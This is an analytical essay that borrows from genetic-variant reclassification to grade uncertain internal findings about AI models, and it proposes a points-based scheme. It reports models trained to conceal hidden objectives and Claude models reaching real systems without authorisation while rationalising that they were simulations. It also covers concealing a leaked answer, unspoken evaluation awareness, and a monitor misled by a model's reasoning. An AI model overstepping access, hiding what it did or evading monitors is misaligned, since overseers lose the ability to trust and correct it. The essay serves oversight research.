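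Cases like these are valuable because nobody made the model go wrong on purpose. But there are very few of them. Researchers also tend to publish their successes, and an answer key made only of successes would make any tool look well calibrated.

The alternative is to give a model a flaw on purpose and see whether auditors can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues built the best-known example. They trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the programs that score AI models during training. One bias was toward recipes containing chocolate, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that first audited the model found the hidden aim. The team that failed had no access to the training data or the model's internals.

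Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with a verbalizer could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Features from a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. The verbalizer also improved the results of agents that had all the training data. But it was nearly a distraction for agents that had only the invented documents and the other early training text, because they could find the answer by searching for "reward model".

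This is evidence that the verbalizer can reveal something a model has learned to hide. But there are several reasons not to treat the success rate of such an audit as the chance of finding a flaw that arose naturally.

The verbalizer revealed the hidden aim when the researchers trained it just before the network's midpoint, where earlier work had already located a feature for that aim. When they trained it two-thirds of the way through, the depth they had used for their five accuracy tests, it mentioned individual biases but not the aim behind them. With a flaw that arose naturally, nobody would know in advance which depth to use.

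The planted flaw was also unusually easy to put into words, because the model had read documents that named and described it. A habit learned from badly designed rewards might not be named or described in anything the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to express some of what its activations contain, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

Every auditor also knew there was a flaw to find. The agents' instructions were to identify the root cause of the model's misalignment, so the prior probability of a flaw was 100%. Like a mammogram study that includes only women with cancer, an exercise like this can measure how often a tool catches a flaw, but not how often it raises a false alarm on a healthy model. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates.

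### What would settle the question

Agreement would take less work to test than calibration. An outside body could copy the design of the genetics trial by collecting 30 episodes, giving about two dozen reviewers the same transcripts, features and verbalizer output, and having each reviewer assign a class independently. No one seems to have published such a trial for internal findings. The trial would be worth repeating with reviewers gathering their own evidence, because that step required judgement at the British clinic.

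Calibration requires findings whose correct explanations are already known. Some could come from models with planted flaws, provided that several teams plant them by different methods and mix in models without planted flaws, in proportions the reviewers don't know. Others could come from naturally occurring cases that someone has already explained by other means, such as the Russian answers, including cases where the first interpretation was wrong. The reviewers would state a probability for each finding before anyone revealed the answers.

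Checking a class's stated rate of harm takes many findings. If the stated rate is 10% and 3 out of 30 findings are harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. With 30 out of 300, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%. To support a limit like the 2% for "probably benign" breast findings, a developer would need about 150 findings, none of them harmful.

The most informative result would be the comparison between planted and natural cases. If reviewers' probabilities were accurate for both, developers could keep planting flaws to calibrate their classes and would have a fair basis for grading. If the probabilities were accurate only for the planted cases, the sceptic would be right about the percentages, however well the reviewers agreed.

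## Which way uncertain findings resolve, and who says so

Keeping an uncertain finding open makes sense only if somebody eventually resolves it. Laboratories that test for inherited cancer have reclassified thousands of variants, so there is good evidence on how often a VUS is reclassified and what its new classification usually is. For AI there are only scattered cases, and the clearest of them was eventually judged more serious than it was at first.

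### How often an answer comes

The largest study, *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing* by Mersch, Brown and colleagues, covers 1.45 million people whom one commercial laboratory in Utah tested between 2006 and 2016. The laboratory classed 26,670 different variants as uncertain and later reclassified 2,048 of them, or 7.7%. Of the reclassified variants, 91.2% became benign or likely benign, and 8.7% became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. By comparison, only 0.7% of variants first classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic moved to a different clinical category, as did 0.2% of those first classed as benign or likely benign.

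Other accounts of the same study give a much higher figure. CLN Stat's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls* reports that the laboratory reclassified nearly 25% of its uncertain variants. Both figures are correct, but the lower one counts each variant once and the higher one counts it every time the laboratory reported it. Suppose a laboratory finds nine uncertain variants in one person each and a tenth in 11 people. If it resolves only the tenth, it has resolved 10% of its variants but 55% of its uncertain results. In the study, 46,890 of 184,327 uncertain results (24.9%) involved a variant that the laboratory later reclassified.

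Dividing those figures gives an average of about 23 results for each reclassified variant and fewer than six for each variant that stayed uncertain. More carriers provide more evidence, so a patient who shares a variant with many unrelated people has a fair chance of an answer. If the variant has been found in only one family, the chance is probably lower than the 7.7% suggests.

The median time to a corrected report was 1.17 years for a downgrade and 1.86 years for an upgrade. These medians exclude the more than nine in ten variants that had no corrected report yet. In southern California, researchers followed 1,816 variants from as early as 1996 until 2017. According to *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care*, laboratories reclassified 17.3% of them after a median of 3.55 years, and one change took 20.2 years. That sample included variants first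 classed as pathogenic, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the Utah figure, but the share of changes that were downgrades was almost the same, at 90.3%. *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene* puts the share of hereditary cancer variants that laboratories reclassify at 3.6% to 12.4%.

### Why most changes are downgrades

The Utah laboratory's result is close to what the points system implies. If an unstudied variant has a 10% chance of being pathogenic, about nine in ten such variants should eventually prove harmless. The match is probably a little lucky, since the uncertain class also contains variants with a much higher chance of being pathogenic, and the laboratory did most of this work before the points system existed.

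The class boundaries also favour downgrades. A variant with no evidence needs 6 points to become likely pathogenic but, on the published cut-offs, only one negative point to become likely benign. Harmless variants can therefore leave the uncertain class sooner, which fits the shorter median time for downgrades. The variants that remain there may therefore include a larger share of harmful ones than the variants resolved so far.

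One smaller study found the opposite pattern. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management* reports on 3,544 patients with breast or ovarian cancer. The researchers reviewed the patients' BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants using updated databases and tests of relatives, and they upgraded 13 uncertain variants and downgraded eight. With only 21 variants, the true share of upgrades could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%, but even 38% is well above 8.7%. Upgrades were more likely from the start because all the patients had cancer and the researchers looked for evidence in their families. The downgrades also affected more patients than the upgrades did, 69 compared with 31.

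### Whether the subclass predicts the outcome

Baylor Genetics, Labcorp, Mass General Brigham and Quest Diagnostics have each divided the uncertain class into three for at least ten years, along lines similar to the draft standard's VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high. Their pooled records cover 151,368 variants of all classes, mostly from 2016 to 2023. In these records, no VUS-low variant was reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for an inherited disease. When a VUS-low variant's classification changed, it was nine times as likely to move toward benign as toward pathogenic. The ratio was six to one for VUS-mid, but only 1.4 to one for VUS-high.

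VUS-high variants were also reclassified most often, at 10.2%. Most of their downgrades were small. Only two fell as far as likely benign and none became benign, so a downgraded variant was usually less suspicious but still uncertain. The subclasses do seem to help predict where a variant will end up, which is a good reason to report them.

The class of 96.7% of variants never changed, mainly because the laboratories had seen most of them only once and had never looked at them again. The figure therefore doesn't show that uncertain variants are nearly impossible to resolve. Labcorp and Quest kept a record of every evaluation, and among variants they evaluated at least twice, about 12% changed class or subclass at Labcorp and 25% at Quest. Those rates are probably higher than they would be if the laboratories re-evaluated every variant, since a laboratory usually returns to a variant because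 another patient has it or new evidence has appeared.

This also weakens the reassuring result for VUS-low. A laboratory that doesn't expect to upgrade these variants has little reason to re-examine them, and it can't upgrade a variant it never re-examines. Baylor leaves VUS-low variants out of its hereditary cancer reports unless the doctor asks for them. The pooled data support this practice, and it spares patients a good deal of pointless worry, but it also means fewer relatives will have the tests that could expose a mistake.

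### What moves a variant

Three kinds of new evidence do most of the work, and they differ in how much anyone has to do to get them.

Testing relatives takes the most effort for each variant. It needs a family that is willing and large enough. The evidence can also change afterwards. In the study of 3,544 patients, the researchers moved five variants from likely benign back to uncertain, which affected 46 patients. They had classified the variants as likely benign partly because healthy people in a comparison group carried them, but some of those people had since developed cancer.

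Growing databases can help to classify a variant without any effort from the patient. As researchers sequence more people, a variant that once looked very rare may turn out to be too common to cause a rare disease. Two laboratories that have each seen one patient with a variant can also share their evidence. Population databases mostly provide evidence that variants are harmless, because most people in them don't have the disease in question. This is probably another reason why uncertain variants tend to be reclassified towards benign.

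The most ambitious approach is to test variants before any patient is found to have them. In 2018, Greg Findlay and colleagues at the University of Washington edited human cells that die if BRCA1 stops working. They introduced nearly 4,000 single-letter changes, almost every one possible in the most important parts of the gene, and recorded which cells survived. The results matched geneticists' existing classifications almost perfectly. They also found more than 400 changes that altered one building block of the protein and stopped the gene from working.

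Suppose an experiment like this counts as strong evidence and is the only evidence about a variant. If the cells survive, the variant drops to −4 points, which makes it likely benign. If the cells die, it rises to only 4 points and is still a VUS. Large experiments can therefore clear many harmless variants by themselves, but other evidence is usually needed to confirm a harmful one. They also work only for genes whose failure produces a measurable effect in a dish.

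### Who gets the uncertain results

Some patients are much more likely than others to receive an uncertain result. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) examined the records of 5,158 adults at two academic medical centres between 2015 and 2024. The ratio of VUSs to pathogenic or likely pathogenic results varied threefold with the patient's self-reported race. It varied more than fourteenfold with the reason for the test, as one would expect if the prior probability of a genetic cause differs greatly between illnesses.

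The difference by race comes largely from who is in the databases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 500 in some population carries a harmless variant. A database with 100,000 people from that population would contain about 200 carriers, which would be strong evidence that the variant doesn't cause a rare disease. A database with only 1,000 of them would contain about two carriers, with a 14% chance of containing none. If it contained none, the laboratory would record the variant as absent from the general population and add a point towards pathogenic. The same harmless variant would then be classified as uncertain, leaning slightly towards harmful, in a patient from a poorly sampled population, but as likely benign in a patient from a well-sampled one.

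If uncertain results in under-studied groups reflect missing data more than real danger, laboratories can be expected to revise them more often as the data arrive. The California study did find the highest overall reclassification rates in minorities, although the pattern for BRCA1 and BRCA2 differed from that for other genes. The people most likely to receive an uncertain result therefore also have the greatest need for someone to tell them when it changes.

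### Who looks again and who tells the patient

Under current American guidance, that somebody is hard to identify. According to Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine*, a summary of the same study, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics calls it a "shared responsibility" of the doctor who ordered the test, the laboratory and the patient. Andrew Stergachis, the study's corresponding author, objects that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility". Patients can seldom know that a laboratory has changed its classification, which makes their share of the responsibility especially odd.

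In the records, at least 1.6% of the classifications that doctors were relying on were out of date compared with ClinVar, a public database. In 26 cases, the laboratory that had tested the patient updated its ClinVar entry but told neither the patient nor the doctor. Stergachis accepts that 26 is a small number, but says that it should be zero. The count is also a minimum in one sense, because the comparison detects only changes that a laboratory has published and misses variants that the laboratory would have reclassified if it had looked.

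A system can re-examine a finding without passing on the result. The Utah laboratory sent out 59,955 amended reports, so large-scale correction is possible. But an amended report goes to whoever ordered the test, and after several years the person who opens it may no longer be treating the patient, who may have moved or changed doctors.

### From an operational failure to misalignment

The best-documented reclassification in AI began with behaviour rather than an internal signal. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test).

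Anthropic had reasons for its mostly lenient verdict. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In two of the three incidents, the models mostly wrote that the systems they reached were part of a simulation. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The newest of the three models also stopped when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic treated as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. But Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had carried on after recognising that its target was real.

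A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The document still left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. On September 9, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and called the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying.

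The transcripts of the three incidents were the same in September as in July. In between, Anthropic had run experiments on them.

Some of the experiments tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was dealing with a real system. Researchers showed each piece of output the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%. It could evidently recognise the signs, but its situation kept it from doing so.

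Researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Later in the transcript, and while it was doing the most serious damage, the share was close to zero. In one comparison, telling the model that nobody monitoring the test would read its answer raised the rate from 13% to 27%. Anthropic doesn't consider that a large effect, but the increase is hard to explain if the model was simply reporting what it believed.

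Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers added signs that the system was real and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. This was the strongest evidence against the explanation that the model acted because it mistakenly believed the system was simulated, since weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. The model reliably abandoned the original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet.

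Another experiment undermined one of the reasons given in July. Anthropic replayed the moment when its newest model had recognised a real company and stopped, running it many times for up to ten further actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck, so that single transcript was weak evidence that newer models respond better.

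Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Extra signs that its target was real made almost no difference to how often it engaged the target, but a notice in the target's own output that access wasn't permitted cut that share from about 69% of runs to 23%. The model seems to have assumed it had permission and never checked. Anthropic judged both models misaligned, but a developer would need to train them differently. A class that records only how serious a finding is would leave out that difference.

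### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic also examined the models' activations. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, patterns associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" were active at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated, the activation verbalizer produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. One would expect both results if the model had unspoken doubts.

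Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and says that it only weakly suggests a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. That seems right, because the verbalizer's output can include made-up details, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it produces "real" when a model is working in a genuine simulation, which would be a natural control. Some descriptions of the model's answers to questions also included "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the verbalizer may only have been summarising the text.

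For the newest model, there was at least a comparison. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, the model answered 225 times that it wouldn't proceed, but in 210 of these answers it then carried on with its task. The verbalizer gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210. Anthropic found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but this comparison group may have been too small for the difference to mean much. If it consisted of the other 15 answers, a verbalizer that gave the sign at the same 5% rate would give none there about half the time by chance.

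The internal evidence was therefore secondary. It agreed with the behavioural experiments, and Anthropic's new reading would have been harder to defend if it hadn't. But the verdict would probably have been the same without this evidence, and nobody could have reached that verdict from the activations alone.

### Taking a model's word for it

Anthropic now says that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was Claude's own account. It attributes the mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a reasonable defence of publishing early, but Anthropic could have published the facts in July and left the cause open.

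One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have made a similar mistake. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When they removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anyone who reads the model's explanation before classifying a finding runs the same risk, so it might be sensible to have one reviewer judge the actions before reading the explanation.

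Anthropic still trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It puts the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the replays with altered evidence. It doesn't claim to have settled what Mythos 5 believed. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief. The behaviour moved to a more serious class although its explanation remained partly uncertain.

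Outsiders had some part in the revision. Anthropic began its first review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The office also singled out the possibility that a model had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion. The delay was longer than the office supposed, because the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January. As with the unexamined variants, the evidence was already in the records, but nobody had a reason to look until something happened elsewhere.

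### The change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's estimate of the overall risk rose during the same months. In February 2026, it put the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions at "very low but not negligible". In April, with Claude Mythos Preview, it described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it changed "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

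Anthropic raised the rating on August 14, while its published view was still that the incidents were mainly operational, so it raised the rating before it had explained the finding. Mowshowitz notes that the risk report's individual claims would support "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

A genetics laboratory that becomes less sure about a variant leaves it in the uncertain class, where doctors shouldn't act on it. Anthropic instead moved its estimate towards harmful when it became less sure about its models. That is safer for a risk that could affect a great many people, and it didn't require anyone to decide first what Mythos 5 had believed.

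### Will findings inside AI models drift towards harmless?

There is some reason to expect that uncertain findings in AI models will also tend to prove harmless. Routine monitoring flags many transcripts in which nothing is wrong, so most flagged signals, like most genetic variants, start with a low prior probability of being harmful. A few findings have already seemed less worrying on closer study. The "deception" in the verbalizer's output about a rigged calculator looked less sinister once researchers examined where it appeared, and the unexpected Russian answers came from badly translated training examples.

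The cybersecurity incidents are weak evidence against such a drift. Anthropic found them by searching its test records for models that had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The search picked out harmful behaviour that had already happened, so these cases are more like a patient with symptoms than a chance finding in a healthy person. Such cases can be expected to turn out serious more often. The incidents do show that an early reassuring explanation can be wrong even when it is sincere and fits everything the model wrote.

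A better reason for doubt is that AI lacks the main kind of evidence that moves variants towards a benign classification. Each healthy carrier added to a database is slight evidence that a variant is harmless, and this evidence accumulates even if nobody is studying the variant. Uneventful use of a model is less informative, because the circumstances that would bring out a harmful tendency may not have arisen. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Clean results from other tests, however many, would have been little evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave in that one.

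A shift toward harmless verdicts would also be harder to interpret for AI findings, because a developer benefits from such verdicts in a way that a genetics laboratory doesn't. Even without bad faith, its staff may close cases too quickly. Anthropic reported in August that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use too long. Those warnings concerned the tasks and not the model's activations, but reviewers of internal signals work under much the same pressures. If nine in ten uncertain AI findings were reclassified as harmless, reviewers might have wrongly dismissed many of them.

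Telling these apart would require a register of findings, and nobody seems to have published one. A developer would have to enter each finding when it first appears, before anyone has explained it, and note whether it came from routine monitoring or from an investigation of bad behaviour. The developer would also have to record every later examination, including those that changed nothing, because otherwise a finding that has survived five examinations would look the same as one that nobody has reopened. The Utah figures show why the register should count both distinct findings and the number of transcripts in which each occurred, since a single common and harmless pattern could otherwise make the whole collection look benign.

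The register would need a few hundred resolved findings to estimate precisely what share proved harmless. Someone outside the developer should also re-examine a random sample of the findings the developer has closed, whether or not new evidence has come in. This would show how often reviewers dismiss findings they shouldn't. The genetics records can't show that for variants nobody re-examined.

Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour beyond what its system cards report, with criteria for what to publish and when. This process could become the equivalent of an amended report to a patient, but it would have to include findings the company had already closed as harmless, because nobody outside would think to ask about those.

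## A grading scheme for internal findings, tried on real cases

A register of open findings is useful only if its entries have grades that different people understand in the same way. Researchers have proposed grades for how well the evidence supports a claim about a network's workings, and for how much harm an AI incident did. But nobody seems to have published a scheme that gives the probability that an internal signal means what its label suggests.

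### Grades that already exist

The nearest proposal comes from Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, and a third that later showed both were partly right. They propose a public record where anyone can add critiques, failed replications and partial results at any time, and they expect guidelines for auditors to develop from it. One of their precedents is GRADE, a framework that doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence.

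Lan and colleagues also sketch letter grades from A to E for claims that a small "circuit" inside a network performs a task and contains no unnecessary parts. They add a ten-item checklist, which includes whether the explanation holds on new data and whether the researchers tried a null baseline. A toy explanation passed eight items and failed two, one of them because nobody had repeated the analysis from different random starting points.

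An invented audit in the same paper shows why a grade should apply to a specific claim. Researchers say they have found the components a model uses to recognise a heart attack from a patient's description. The auditors reproduce the results, but notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare "urgent" with "not urgent", several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect, so the original measurements are repeatable but don't support the researchers' interpretation.

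Other work grades the wording of claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of its method. Language models did most of the labelling. When 43 of the claims were checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a simpler label. It colours its citations by whether the work was formally published, and warns readers not to take the colour as a sign of quality.

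There are many more scales for severity. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar five-level scale with examples for each level, and the top level for physical harm starts at a million deaths. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ties each of four levels to an action, much as radiologists do. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures go to periodic sampling, and negligible ones can wait.

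OpenAI already uses severity levels to monitor its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of sessions, no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because staff were testing the monitor.

Most of these scales need an event to grade. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a widely used definition of an AI incident, which requires that a system caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. An active "guilt" feature would not meet that definition. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) grade evidence instead, scoring each report from 0 to 9 on how strongly and credibly it points to scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals). They searched more than 183,000 transcripts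 posted on X and counted 698 incidents with a score of at least 5. But these transcripts show only what a model wrote and did, so this method can't grade a model's activations.

### Why certainty and severity need separate scales

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 13 of them involving Mythos Preview. It rates each case on four tiers for overreach and four for deception. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which is a practical measure of severity. But it defines overreach as how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its scope, so a grader first has to decide what the agent knew, and the internal findings in this series are uncertain on that point.

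The warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also combine the two. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree. A finding can therefore move up because the evidence improved or because the behaviour appeared in real use, and the level alone doesn't show which.

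Severity also depends on whether it measures the harm done or the harm that was possible. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tried its criteria on a security hole in a platform for AI agents. The harm done rated 2 to 3, but the harm possible if someone had exploited the hole rated 4 to 5. For an internal finding, the possible harm is usually what matters, because most findings come from training or testing, where little has gone wrong yet.

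Multiplying probability by severity to get one number requires knowing how much worse each severity level is than the one below. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) points out that severity labels give an order but don't justify equal distances between levels. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) did assign numeric weights to the severity of self-driving car incidents, but 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, so the weighted analysis depended heavily on a few serious cases and the weights chosen for them.

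### A small scheme

The scheme below is an illustration. Its weights are assumptions that nobody has measured, and it borrows its arithmetic from genetics.

A reviewer starts by writing down a claim that could be false, such as "the model represented emptying the files as wrong," rather than a label such as "guilt." The claim starts with a 10% probability of being true, and each point multiplies the odds by 2.08. The signal that first drew attention earns no points, because without it there would be no claim to score.

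| Evidence about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| The model does something that fits the claim and would worry a reader who couldn't see the signal | +4 |
| Steering changes behaviour as the claim predicts, clearly more than random control directions do | +4 |
| A further method with separate sources of error agrees | +2 each |
| The signal changes as predicted when somebody alters the situation | +2, or −2 if it doesn't change |
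| The finding recurs in later snapshots | +1 |
| An innocent cause accounts for the signal, such as the model merely reading about the concept | −4 |

Acts and steering count most because they connect the signal to behaviour. Recurrence counts least because a faulty tool can make the same mistake on every snapshot. Failing to find a behaviour in a later version does not count against the finding, since training may have removed it and the claim about the earlier version would still be true.

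Severity has three levels, with no numerical scores. It is low if the tendency would spoil only the current task, moderate if people could come to rely on something false or a bad habit could spread, and high if the tendency could defeat a safeguard or seriously harm people. The reviewer assumes the claim is true and rates the consequences, without considering how likely the claim is.

### Three cases scored

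For the emptied files, the claim is that the model represented its actions as wrong. For the widened confidence interval, the claim is that the model widened it to hide that it had seen the answer. For unspoken evaluation awareness, the claim is that the model recognised some of the audits as tests without saying so.

| Evidence | Emptied files | Widened interval | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
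| Matching act | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Steering | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Written reasoning agrees | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second internal tool agrees | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered situation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent cause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **8** | **5** |
| Probability from a 10% start | 10% | 97.5% | 81% |
| Probability from a 1% start | 1% | 78% | 28% |

The emptied files score 0 points because the only published evidence is the feature that started the inquiry. Under the table's wording, the workaround doesn't count as a matching act, since a reader who couldn't see the "guilt" signal would have found a valid solution and moved on. Counting it would add 4 points and raise the probability from 10% to 68%, so the estimate depends on one judgement about one line of the table. Severity is moderate, because training on the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

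The widened interval earns 4 points because the model submitted the leaked number without disclosing it. Its written reasoning about looking "not implausibly tight" adds 2, and the verbalizer's agreement with the features adds another 2:

odds = 1/9 × 2.08⁸ ≈ 39 to 1

That is a probability of 97.5%. The harm was small, but severity is high because a model that hides where a number came from could also hide where a safety test result came from.

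Evaluation awareness gets most of its points from steering. When Anthropic suppressed the awareness, the model mentioned tests less and cooperated more with misuse. Random control directions had weaker effects, but so did some of the awareness directions, so the full 4 points are generous. The recurrence point is easier to defend, because several versions of Mythos Preview showed high rates of unspoken awareness in some scenarios, including ones where the model faced a threat of shutdown.

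Two other results get no credit under the scheme. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The much lower rate in real coding sessions doesn't count as an altered situation, because the subject matter differed too. Severity is moderate on the present evidence. Even with awareness suppressed, no audit transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

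### Changing the assumptions

The emptied files came from routine monitoring, so a starting probability of 1% may suit them better, which would lower their final probability from 10% to 1%. On a strict reading, they would then no longer be classed as uncertain, even though nobody had learned anything new. A reviewer who trusts feature labels could just as reasonably start at 50% and stay there. At any of these probabilities, the developer should still supply the missing deletion tool, and none of them justifies treating the signal as an alarm.

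The widened interval depends on a different assumption, that errors in the features and the verbalizer are independent. They may not be, because both tools use the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such tools generally agree strongly, which could mean that both are accurate or that both pick up the same misleading pattern. But they sometimes disagree. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file, the verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned a grader while no grader feature was active. Anthropic suspected that its feature dictionary lacked one.

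If the two tools count as a single source, the interval loses 2 points:

odds = 1/9 × 2.08⁶ = 9 to 1

The probability is now exactly 90%, so the claim only just stays in the top class. All 6 remaining points come from what the model did and wrote, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the internal tools, though they add detail to the account.

The grade for evaluation awareness is less secure. In later models, Anthropic's steering sometimes had no more effect than steering with control directions. If that casts doubt on the April experiment and the steering result deserves only 2 points, the total drops to 3 and the probability to 50%. With no points for steering, the probability is 19%.

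The ranking is more robust than the percentages. The widened interval ranks first and the emptied files last with either starting probability, and also when the two internal tools are counted as one. But the ranking does depend on the weights. If a good steering experiment were worth 8 points, evaluation awareness would rank first.

### What each class leads to

A class should tell people what to do next, when to look again and what could change their minds.

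| Class | Points | Action | Look again | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not as claimed | Below 0 | Keep the record | When it comes up in a random check of closed findings | A matching act, especially in real use |
| Uncertain, low | 0 to 1 | Repair any faulty task; don't train against the signal | At the next snapshot and before release | A test that alters the situation |
| Uncertain, middle | 2 to 3 | Run the cheapest experiment that could change the class | Within a month and before release | Steering compared with random directions |
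| Uncertain, high | 4 to 5 | As above, and prepare a remedy | Within two weeks and before release | A method that doesn't read activations |
| Supported | 6 or more | Treat the claim as true, look for its cause in training and report it | In every later model | An innocent cause, or a failed replication |

The point ranges assume a starting probability of 10%, and a reviewer who chooses a different one should use the probabilities instead. If an uncertain finding is of high severity, the developer should also limit what the model can access until somebody resolves the finding. When a finding of high severity is supported, people need to be able to intervene at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour pages staff who can stop a workload.

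The emptied-files finding would be in the low uncertain class. The next experiment should compare runs with and without the user's permission. If the "guilt" feature responds to permission, the finding gains 2 points and its probability rises to 32%. A convincing steering result would then raise it to 90%. If the feature doesn't respond, the finding loses 2 points and its probability drops to about 3%.

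Evaluation awareness is in the high uncertain class, one point short of the top. The most useful test would be to rewrite the same audits to look more like real use, without changing what the user asks for. If the verbalizer then mentioned tests less often, the total would be 7 points, or 95%. This evidence would still come from activations, so a cautious reviewer might also want to see the model's behaviour change.

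Every entry should name a reviewer outside the development team who can raise or lower its class. The developer could submit evidence and object publicly, but couldn't lower the class by itself. METR's catalogue shows that outsiders can grade a company's incidents from public material, although METR notes that this material often has too little detail to interpret easily. METR also uses Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within each tier. For findings about Claude models, a person or another developer's model would be better, since related models may share blind spots.

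### Where the scheme fails

Nobody has measured the starting probability. It should depend on the tool, the concept and whether the finding came from routine monitoring or an investigation, so a single figure for all three cases is almost certainly wrong for at least one of them. Ten points could overcome a poor guess, but none of the three cases has that many.

The weights have no better basis. Starting from 1%, the widened interval reaches only 78%, which seems too low for a model that wrote down why it was choosing the interval. That suggests 2 points is too few for such explicit reasoning. Raising the weight until the case came out right would only build the author's existing opinion into the scheme. A proper test would use cases whose answers are known independently.

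There is also a problem that better weights wouldn't solve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- The estimate may vary by chance.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The researchers may have measured something other than what they claim.

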